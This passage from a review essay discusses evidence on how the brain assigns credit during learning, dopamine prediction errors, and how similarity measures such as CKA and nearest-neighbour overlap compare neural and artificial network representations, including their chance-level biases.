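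Francioni and colleagues recorded calcium signals, which indicate activity, near each neuron's cell body and further up its apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers fitted a line to predict the size of the dendritic signal from the signal near the cell body, then analysed how the measured dendritic signal differed from the prediction. Relative to this prediction, the dendritic signal was stronger when the pattern was approaching the target than when it was moving away in neurons that helped, and weaker in neurons that hindered. All six mice showed this reversal.

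The signals were noisy. A decoder using the leftover dendritic activity from the two seconds before a trial ended correctly classified trials as successes or failures 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Activating inhibitory neurons that suppress apical dendrites eliminated the opposing signals and disrupted learning. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, which quotes its senior researcher, Mark Harnett, describing it as the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

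The reversal is good evidence against a single broadcast signal as the whole explanation, but much weaker evidence for backpropagation, because feedback alignment and prospective configuration also give each neuron its own signal. The dendrites tracked whether the error was rising or falling, while classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so they were the output layer of the task. The experiment did not test whether errors are passed to neurons further back, which is the hard part of credit assignment. Suppressing the dendrites also made the neurons less active overall, which could have impaired learning by itself. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dendritic activity may be part of the moment-to-moment computation rather than a teaching signal.

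### Several rules in one neuron

In most artificial networks, the same learning rule applies to every weight. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama found at least two rules in single neurons (*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, 2025). They tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a task, which was to press a lever after a tone (Dolan, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, 2025). Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses. Synapses on the basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired. Preventing the neurons from firing reduced strengthening in the basal dendrites but not in the apical ones.

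The experiment covered one type of neuron in one area, and the mixture of rules may differ elsewhere. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) found that when mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it in the auditory cortex grew stronger in the apical tuft but not in the basal dendrites. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* reports that in the hippocampus, a single long-lasting electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it. Ordinary network training is very different, because it changes connections in many small steps.

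Neither of the rules that Wright and colleagues found includes an error signal, but this doesn't exclude learning from errors. If feedback first changes which neurons fire, a rule that depends only on local activity can change synaptic strengths in a way that reduces the error.

### Activity that changes before the weights

Prospective configuration, the theory that Song and colleagues propose, works in this way. The network first settles into the activity it ought to have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely. Song and colleagues implement it with predictive coding networks, in which the hidden activity adjusts itself to reduce the total mismatch between layers. For the bear, with the outputs held at their correct values, the mismatch is

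$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - wx)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - ah)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - bh)^2.$$

With all the weights at 1, it is lowest when $h = 2/3$. At this level, the network's prediction for the smell is too low, so $b$ has to increase. Each weight changes by its local error times the activity of the unit that feeds it, scaled by the step size. With a step size of 0.5, $w$ falls to 0.83, $a$ falls to 0.78 and $b$ rises to 1.11. The network then predicts 0.65 for the sound and 0.93 for the smell. After the backpropagation step, its prediction for the sound was about the same, but its prediction for the smell was 0.8.

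The theory predicts that the outcome of a trial will change activity throughout the network before the synapses change. It also predicts learning about things that are absent. In an existing experiment that Song and colleagues modelled, people moved a stick to a target while something pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, a single trial combined the "blue" push with a red background. This changed how people compensated the next time the background was blue. In the model, the push reactivates a hidden unit that represents the blue context, so its connections can change. In the network trained by backpropagation, that unit stays silent and its connections do not change.

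The second case comes from brain scans of people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded. When a choice went unrewarded, a signal of expected reward in the medial prefrontal cortex fell if the person chose the same option again but rose if the person switched. People had apparently learned to treat a missing reward from one option as evidence in favor of the other. Prospective configuration reproduced this pattern, but backpropagation did not.

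These results favour a learner that infers the context before it changes its connections, but other learners can do that too. Bayesian models had already explained both findings. The networks trained by backpropagation received the outcome only as a target, and they might have learned to infer the context if they had also received it as an input. The theory's most distinctive claim is that neurons settle into new activity before their synapses change, and neither experiment recorded this.

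The difference from backpropagation is also partly one of degree. Song and colleagues note that if hidden activity in a predictive coding network moves only a few steps before the weights change, the weight changes are the same as in backpropagation. Similarly, in the cortical error neuron model, weak feedback produces learning like backpropagation, while strong feedback gives neurons targets to reach. Physiologists could therefore ask how far feedback moves a neuron's activity before its synapses change, rather than whether the brain uses one rule or the other.

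### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-supported parallel between a brain signal and a learning algorithm concerns dopamine. In temporal-difference learning, a method for learning to predict rewards, the learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward to expect in each situation $s$. At each moment it computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it has just received and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A positive $\delta_t$ means that things have turned out better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for the earlier situation.

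Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. At first the juice is a surprise and produces an error of 1. After learning, the unexpected tone produces the error of 1 and the juice produces none. If the juice then does not arrive, the error is −1. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) also describes the error in temporal-difference models as matching dopamine recordings from standard conditioning experiments.

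Temporal-difference learning drew on earlier psychological models of conditioning, so part of this resemblance may come from those models. A later version, distributional reinforcement learning, gives stronger evidence because computer scientists developed it to improve artificial agents before anyone looked for it in dopamine neurons. It learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. One way to do this is to have units differ in how fast they learn from rewards above and below their predictions. If a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 9, a unit that learns equally fast in both cases settles at a prediction of 5. One that learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles at 7, and one that learns three times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles at 3. A reward of 6 is then below the prediction of 7 but above the other two.

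In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reanalysed recordings from mice that had received rewards of seven sizes. Dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be for their response to change from a decrease to an increase. Neurons that switched at larger rewards also responded more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones, as distributional reinforcement learning predicts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same relationship in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, where neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. The striatum may contain a circuit for such learning. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* reports that one pathway there learns mainly from positive errors and another mainly from negative ones, so together they could carry information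 about the range of rewards.

A recent challenge concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained two groups of 19 thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 seconds for the other. The mice with short waits needed 94 trials on average before they began licking in response to the tone, and those with long waits needed 8.8, so both groups needed about an hour and a half of training. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. The number of trials scaled the same way with waits of 30 and 300 seconds.

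Standard temporal-difference models treat the amount learned per trial as a free parameter, so they don't predict this rule. Making the parameter proportional to the wait would describe the finding without explaining it. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective model, in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for its cause. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that the model credits a cue if the memory of it is stronger when rewards arrive than it is on average.

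The dispute is unresolved. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they arrived without a cue than when another cue preceded them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers another explanation, that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, so that extra rewards after the second cue also support the first. *Putting desire on a budget* describes an older disagreement about whether dopamine drives learning about what is valuable or affects how strongly animals act on what they already know. Dopamine still matches prediction errors in ordinary conditioning, but that match is no longer enough to identify the algorithm that produces it.

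Even if the temporal-difference account is right, it leaves most of credit assignment unexplained. The error indicates that an outcome was better than expected, but not which of millions of synapses contributed to the outcome. In artificial networks that learn to play games, temporal-difference learning supplies the error at the output, and backpropagation then distributes it among the weights. Dopamine could supply the error in a brain that distributes credit in a completely different way.

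### Whether the rule affects generalisation

Two systems with the same learning rule can generalise differently. Backpropagation trained both the rich and the lazy networks in Holton and colleagues' study, and both the ordinary and the shape-based versions of ResNet-50. Different rules can also produce similar features, as the many algorithms that learn edge detectors show. Finding backpropagation in the cortex, or ruling it out, would therefore not establish whether brains and networks share an inductive bias.

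The learning rule can still matter when everything else is equal. Song and colleagues could test this because a predictive coding network gives the same answers as an ordinary network with the same weights. They trained the first with prospective configuration and the second with backpropagation, using the same data and the best step size for each. Prospective configuration reached a lower error on new images when the weights changed after every example, as they presumably must in an animal. It also did better with few training examples. Backpropagation depended much more on averaging its changes over a batch of examples. Prospective configuration also learned faster, and this advantage grew with depth in networks of up to 15 layers. Without a hidden layer, both rules move the outputs straight towards their targets.

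Networks trained with prospective configuration also forgot less when they alternated between two sets of clothing categories. Song and colleagues count this as evidence for prospective configuration as a theory of the brain, arguing that brains suffer less interference than networks trained by backpropagation. Holton and colleagues' experiment weakens that argument, because many people in it overwrote an old rule with a similar new one, much as ordinary networks did.

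Most of these tests used small sets of simple images and measured accuracy, not which rule the network had learned. Lower error could mean that prospective configuration finds different features, or that it finds the same ones more reliably from noisy single examples. To tell which, researchers could start two networks from the same weights, train one with each learning rule until they were equally accurate, and then compare their kernels and their answers to images whose shape and texture suggest different answers. If both matched, not knowing the brain's learning rule would matter little for comparisons of what brains and networks have learned.

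## Measures of representational similarity and their chance levels

No two systems have exactly the same kernel, so researchers need a score for how closely two representations match. They use several scores, which differ in what counts as a match. To compute any of them, researchers present the same $n$ inputs to both systems and put the responses in two tables, $X$ and $Y$. Each table has a row for every input and a column for every unit, neuron or point in a brain scan. Researchers then usually subtract each column's average from its entries.

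### Four ways to compare responses

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain responses from a network's activations. For each neuron, the researcher looks for the weighted sum of the network's units that comes closest to the neuron's responses. This means choosing the weights $B$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y - XB \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights and so limits overfitting. The researcher then predicts the responses to inputs left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, often the median over all neurons.

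Leaving some inputs out of the fit is essential, because a network with at least as many units as inputs can usually fit any set of responses perfectly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove more generally that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all representations that are wide enough, whatever they represent.

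Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, involves no fitting. For each system, the researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs, such as one minus the correlation between their activity patterns. If $D_X$ and $D_Y$ list these dissimilarities, the score is

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(D_X),\, \text{rank}(D_Y)\big).$$

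Only the ranks count, so two systems with quite different distances can still score 1 if they put the pairs in the same order.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the kernels themselves. With $K_X = XX^T$ and $K_Y = YY^T$,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y \rangle}{\lVert K_X \rVert\,\lVert K_Y \rVert} = \frac{\lVert Y^T X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^T X \rVert\,\lVert Y^T Y \rVert}.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding the results, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotation and overall scaling don't affect CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues chose it for comparing networks partly for this reason. They observed that networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on the directions in which activity varies most, which a measure unaffected by stretching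 would miss.

Mutual nearest neighbours is the measure behind much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each input $i$, the researcher finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each system, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and computes the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Two mango codes show how much the choice of measure matters. The first is the code from the discussion of spectral bias, in which softness had an eigenvalue of 2 and colour one of 0.5. In the second, the colour neuron responds more strongly than the softness neuron. Given the same two examples, readouts of the two codes make opposite predictions about a soft green mango. The table gives each measure's score for this pair of codes over the four mangoes, using ordinary distance as the dissimilarity for RSA.

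| Measure | Differences it ignores | Score for the two mango codes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | Stretching or mixing of the network's units, and features that only the network has | 1 |
| RSA | Anything that leaves the order of the dissimilarities unchanged | 0.5 |
| CKA | Rotation and overall scale | 0.47 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | Exact distances, and all relations beyond the nearest neighbour | 0 |

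The regression in an encoding model can give a perfect score to two codes with opposite inductive biases, because it can halve one neuron's response and double another's. A high score shows that a weighted sum of the network's responses can predict the brain's responses, but it doesn't show that the network and the brain would generalise alike from a few examples.

### Noise ceilings and differences between brains

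No model can predict the random variation in responses to the same picture, and this variation sets the noise ceiling. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimated the ceiling for a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. Thirty people had judged the same 1,000 sets, and 67.8% of the time a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other 29. A model that always gave the majority answer would therefore match a person's answer only about two-thirds of the time.

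With brain recordings, researchers often divide the model's score by an estimate of how reliable the data are. Suppose a neuron's average responses in two halves of the trials correlate at 0.64, and the predictions from regressions fitted separately to each half correlate at 0.81. The divisor is the square root of the product of these correlations, 0.72, so a raw score of 0.54 becomes 0.75.

This correction allows for noise but not for differences between individuals. Even a perfect copy of one monkey's visual cortex would not fully match another monkey's. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather and colleagues therefore propose that a model should be as close to a brain as brains are to one another. Researchers would use the same measure and noise correction to find the distance between every pair of brains and between the model and every brain. The model passes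 if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Brains usually match one another less well than repeated recordings from the same brain do, so the brain-to-brain score tends to be easier for a model to reach than the noise ceiling. Feather and colleagues report that models already reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain score on some standard visual recordings, though they fall far short on others.

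Poor data make the test even easier to pass, because sparse or noisy recordings lower the similarity between brains. Feather and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the datasets, and recommend checking whether brain-to-brain similarity keeps rising as researchers record more neurons or show more images. Having few animals is a harder problem to solve. With three monkeys, there are only three pairs of brains and three comparisons with the model. Even if the model is further from every monkey than any two monkeys are from each other, a rank test gives a probability of 1 in 20, which is not below the usual threshold of 0.05. The rank test could then never fail a model, so the result would depend entirely on the comparison of averages.

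The result also depends on the measure, because each measure defines its own test, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. With a regression, a model could pass even if its inductive bias were unlike that of any of the brains. Feather and colleagues advise using the strictest measure that suits the scientific question.

### Scores for unrelated systems

Two unrelated systems score above zero on CKA, and their score rises with the number of units. The diagonal of each system's kernel holds each input's similarity to itself. As systems get wider, the similarities between different inputs shrink relative to the diagonal. Eventually both kernels have a large diagonal and little else, so they match regardless of what the systems represent.

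Some arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Suppose both systems have $d$ units, all independent and equally variable, with activity that follows a bell curve. Each of the $d^2$ entries of $Y^TX$ then has an average square of $n-1$, so the numerator of CKA averages $d^2(n-1)$. In $X^TX$, the $d$ diagonal entries are sums of squares and much larger, and the squared entries of the whole table add up to $d(n-1)(n+d)$ on average. The same is true of $Y^TY$. Dividing the averages gives

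$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2(n-1)}{d(n-1)(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated systems of 100 units score about 0.09, and two of 1,000 units score 0.5. For $n$ inputs and two systems of $d$ units each, an approximation in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, gives almost the same result, $d/(n+d+1)$. Units in real networks are correlated, so a layer behaves as if it had fewer units, and its chance level is usually lower than its width suggests.

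Width also inflates the score when the two systems really are somewhat similar. If the true CKA is $c$ and each unit shares part of its activity with a partner in the other system, the same arithmetic gives a score of $(nc+d)/(n+d)$. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, a true value of 0.25 would appear as about 0.63.

Murphy and colleagues show that this can mislead researchers who work with brain data. They compared two image networks with the brain responses of people who had seen the same photographs, then shuffled the responses so that each photograph was paired with the response to another. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one for brain scans, and no higher for magnetic recordings. In both cases it rose from layer to layer even after shuffling, which could easily be mistaken for a finding about the networks. A corrected version, debiased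 CKA, gave zero for the shuffled data, and with the correct pairing it gave a small positive score for the scans but not for the magnetic recordings.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If the systems are unrelated, the expected score for $n$ inputs is $k/(n-1)$, the probability that a given one of an input's $k$ neighbours in one system is also among its $k$ neighbours in the other. With $k=10$ and 1,000 inputs it is about 0.01, however wide the systems are. Huh and colleagues used this kind of measure and reported an alignment of 0.16 between language and vision models, which is low compared with the maximum of 1 but about sixteen times the chance level.

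### Choosing the best layers, and a proper zero

Scores are also inflated when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, as Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often do this because they rarely know in advance which layers correspond. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 100 layers each have 10,000. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still have more opportunities for a high score. They are often wider too, which adds to the inflation.

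To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs. If the comparison uses photographs and their captions, they pair each photograph with a random caption and compute the score again. After repeating this a few hundred times, they take the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

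For example, if CKA is 0.55 and $\tau$ is 0.51, the calibrated score is 0.08. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the method applies the same shuffle to every layer and takes the best pair from each shuffle, so the shuffled scores are also inflated by selection. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best would leave some of that inflation. In simulations with unrelated data, calibrated scores stayed at zero regardless of width and depth.

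Shuffling works with any measure, unlike the correction in debiased CKA, but it assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not interchangeable, so a researcher would have to shuffle whole videos. Beating the shuffled scores shows only that the two systems' responses are related in some way. Two systems that responded only to a picture's brightness would easily beat the shuffled scores.

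### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts from Wikipedia. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, and at 8 the formula for unrelated systems gives a CKA of 0.89.

Before calibration, CKA rose with the ability of the language model, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. Its correlation with the models' ranking was 0.86, which calibration reduced to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of language models with video models showed a similar contrast.

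The models' representations became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since two systems with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement rather than a refutation, and a correlation of 0.45 leaves room for a weak global trend.

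*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this reading. Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in that it looks only at nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, and either difference could explain the contrast. To separate them, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, which covers the whole set of inputs but still ignores exact distances. The tree is built by linking the two closest inputs, then repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups until all the inputs are connected. With 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two systems' trees have in common.

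After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally grew with the size of the models, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its rescaled lengths in the two systems and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when $\tau$ is 0.1 and practically zero when $\tau$ is 0.01.

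| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were expected to fall, because a stricter weight can only lower them. The trend with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that whether a measure requires distances to agree matters much more than its scale. Scale still made a difference at strict tolerances. The share of pairs with significant tree overlap fell from 98.5% at a tolerance of 0.01 to 85.3% at 0.001 and 40.2% at 0.0001. The share for neighbours was still 100% at 0.001 and fell to 89.7% at 0.0001.

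You et al. have shown that the earlier comparison mixed two things. Their evidence for global convergence is weaker, because a spanning tree is partly a measure of local structure. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. Across the 204 pairs, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968, as expected if they largely measured the same thing. You et al. say that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

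On either reading, the remaining agreement is about which items are near each other. Huh and colleagues predicted more, with a proof that ideal networks would have the same kernel apart from a constant. The kernel, including its distances, determines how a linear readout generalises from a few examples. Two systems with the same neighbours but different distances could therefore still have different inductive biases, although a learner that copied the answer from the nearest known example would generalise identically in both. The models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how closely the leading models of 2026 agree.

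### Known networks as stand-in brains

Researchers often rank networks by how well they match a brain and infer that the brain is built like the best match. Some have used such rankings to argue that the visual cortex relies on feedback connections. No one has a complete wiring diagram of a human or monkey visual cortex to check this inference against. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested it by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design was known.

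The study used six network designs, including three convolutional networks, a transformer, and a network with feedback called CORnet-S. One network at a time stood in for the brain, and the study recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers while it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects. The study then tested how well each of the six designs matched the recordings. The candidate with the same design as the stand-in usually had different starting weights. Real experiments are unlikely to have better conditions, because the recordings had no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates.

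With regression, the correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored higher for several. When the stand-in brain was ResNet18, which has no feedback, CORnet-S sometimes scored higher, so a researcher would have wrongly inferred feedback connections. With CKA, the correct design always scored highest, though sometimes narrowly, and the margin grew when Han and colleagues recorded every unit.

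They also found that natural or realistic images separated the designs better than pictures of textures and noise, and recommended using more natural images. But the texture set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000. The formula for unrelated systems gives a CKA of 0.96 for two sets of 3,000 independent units on 135 images, which leaves little room for differences between designs. Part of the advantage of natural images may therefore come from the larger number of images in those sets.

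No candidate will have exactly the brain's design, so a more realistic aim is to identify a general feature of it. Han and colleagues tested whether scores could be used to distinguish convolution from attention, the central operation in transformers. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three stand-in brains, leaving out any candidate with the same design as the stand-in. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and they did not differ significantly in 15 of the stand-ins' layers for CKA and 10 for regression.

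Similarity scores partly reflect architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that networks with feedback, trained on the same task, clustered by architecture when compared using CKA. But scores also depend on the images, the number of recorded units and the details of each candidate network. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. A somewhat higher score on the monkey data would therefore be weak evidence that a network better describes the brain's wiring.

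Avitan and Golan included the noise that Han and colleagues had left out, and used human judgements instead of recordings. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices by applying a linear transformation to each model's representation, and then made each model's choices as variable as people's. They generated choices from each fitted model in turn, refitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked which one best predicted choices about new images. Guessing would identify the model that generated the choices 5% of the time. Accuracy improved with more data but levelled off below 80%, even with millions of choices.

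The mistakes were systematic, with some models regularly outperforming the models that had generated the data. Avitan and Golan trace them mainly to the fitted transformation, which changes each model's geometry and can erase differences between models. Some fitting is reasonable because people differ from one another, and even a model that works as people do is unlikely to weight every feature as they do. But the flexibility that improves a model's predictions also makes it harder to tell which model is right.

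Han and colleagues suggest choosing stimuli on which the candidate designs make different predictions, much as Golan and colleagues did with controversial images. For instance, if each unit in a network receives input from only a small patch of the image, distant parts of the image should not interact in the network's early layers, whereas in a densely connected network they can. Researchers could look for such interactions in brain recordings and check the result against anatomy.

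## Brain recordings compared with vision and language models

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that convolutional networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. None of the networks had learned from brain data. The last layer of the best network predicted about half of the explainable variation in inferior temporal cortex, and a middle layer best matched V4, an earlier area. The finding suggested that better image classifiers would also be better models of the brain.

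### A comparison of 630 models

Guobin Shen and colleagues tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with functional MRI scans of four people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. These scans track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed a caption for each one.

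The researchers used CKA to compare each model with 180 regions of the cortex. A model's alignment score was its average CKA with the best-matching 5% of regions, measured three-quarters of the way through its layers. Across language models, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with a composite of reasoning and knowledge tests. Across vision models, it had a correlation of 0.53 with ImageNet accuracy.

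During training, alignment also rose earlier than performance. Vision models reached about 85% of their maximum alignment after a fifth of training, while their accuracy improved more gradually. In language models, alignment levelled off after about a tenth of training, when scores on two language benchmarks had reached only about half their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance.

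The language model result compares a model's response to a caption with the brain response of a person who was looking at a picture, not reading or listening. The alignment extended well beyond the brain's language areas. The correlation of 0.89 is therefore more relevant to the Platonic idea that images and text lead to similar representations than to how people process language.

### Whether the scores are inflated

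Larger language models are usually both wider and more capable. Width inflates CKA, so it could produce part of the correlation by itself. Shen and colleagues don't describe a correction for width or a baseline with shuffled images. They compressed only representations with more than 4,096 dimensions.

Their choice of kernel could add to the problem. In place of inner products, they used

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

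where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are a system's responses to two inputs and $\sigma$ is a fixed width between 20 and 100. Suppose a layer has $d$ independent units, each with a variance of 1. The average squared distance between two responses is then $2d$. If $\sigma$ is 60, the typical similarity between two inputs is about 0.76 with 1,000 units but only 0.33 with 4,000, while each input's similarity to itself remains 1. The wider layer's kernel therefore has a more prominent diagonal, which can inflate its CKA. Larger activations have the same effect as extra units.

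Model depth is less of a concern because Shen and colleagues took every model's score at the same relative depth, so deeper models did not get more chances at a high score. However, they selected the best regions for each model, which inflates the scores but gives no obvious advantage to better models.

Some of their evidence suggests that width does not fully explain the correlation of 0.89. Fine-tuning does not change a model's width, but one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had higher alignment and performance than the original model, and one of Gemma 2 was lower on both. Measures based on nearest neighbours, whose chance level does not depend on width, also ranked similarities much as CKA did. But calibration roughly halved a similar correlation in Gröger and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, and it could do the same to this one.

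The results were almost identical for all four people, with correlations between them of at least 0.997 for language models and 0.970 for vision models. Shen and colleagues attribute this to universal principles of computation. The agreement shows that the results hardly depend on whose brain the researchers use. But the same models were used in every comparison, so a property of the models, such as width, would also produce agreement. The agreement is also suspiciously close for brains that differ and that responded to different photographs. Shuffling the images separately for each person would help to explain it, because agreement that survived the shuffling could not come from what the brains and models represent.

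Width cannot explain the changes during training, because it stays constant. But alignment is not necessary for performance just because it rises first. Accuracy improves only when a model's highest-scoring answer changes, while the similarities among its internal representations can change as soon as its weights do. Many measures of internal structure would therefore rise before accuracy. In the middle layers of the language models, alignment fell somewhat after the first tenth of training, while performance kept improving.

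### Why different vision models match the brain equally well

In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models with scans from the same collection. When other factors were equal, convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in the visual cortex about equally well, and networks trained on images alone did about as well as those trained to match images with captions. The choice of training images made the largest difference, which fits the view of Bosch and colleagues that a system's representations depend on the conditions under which it learns.

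Many of the models reached similar scores although their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues warned that the usual methods of comparison may be too flexible. Shen and colleagues grouped models by which brain regions each one matched, and the groups mostly followed architecture. Architecture may have mattered more in their study because they used CKA, which, unlike regression, cannot reweight a network's features to fit the brain recordings.

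Chen and Bonner (2025) measured how consistently each dimension of a network's activity reappeared in other networks, including ones with very different designs. The most consistent dimensions were also the most similar to human brain responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by choosing stimuli instead of dimensions. They selected some sentences and images that different models represented similarly and others that they represented differently. The models matched brain responses better for the stimuli they represented similarly. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extends the evidence to 162 models and to monkeys. Dimensions common to these models predicted both neural activity in macaque inferior temporal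 cortex and people's similarity judgements.

These findings are good evidence that networks and brains are more than vaguely similar, because the dimensions they share recur across network designs. But almost all of these networks learned from photographs that people had taken, so the dimensions may partly reflect human choices.

Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2025 that image classifiers are no longer becoming better models of biological vision as their accuracy improves. Scores on three benchmarks of how well networks match primate vision once rose with accuracy, but they levelled off and in some cases fell as networks approached or passed human accuracy. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks now rely on visual strategies that primates do not use.

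This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, who report that alignment keeps increasing as performance approaches the limit of a benchmark. But accuracy accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the vision models' alignment (a correlation of 0.53). Their sample also includes many small, weak models, so the overall correlation could be positive even if alignment had stopped improving among the best models. They also found that a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than a straight line. The two studies used different measures and data, so a fair test would compare only the most accurate models, using the same recordings and a calibrated score.

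One hypothesis that would explain most of these results is that early in training, networks acquire a small set of dimensions that they share with the brain, and that weak networks acquire them only partly. Once a network has them, further gains in accuracy could come from features that the brain doesn't use. Alignment would then rise quickly at first and differ between weak and strong models, but vary little among strong ones. The hypothesis also fits the metamer evidence, in which many of the network invariances that people lacked were specific to one network. Researchers could test it by measuring when the shared dimensions appear during training.

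Even if all strong networks share these dimensions with the brain, they could still learn new tasks differently from the brain, because the dimensions might account for little of the networks' activity.

### Simple features that predict language scores

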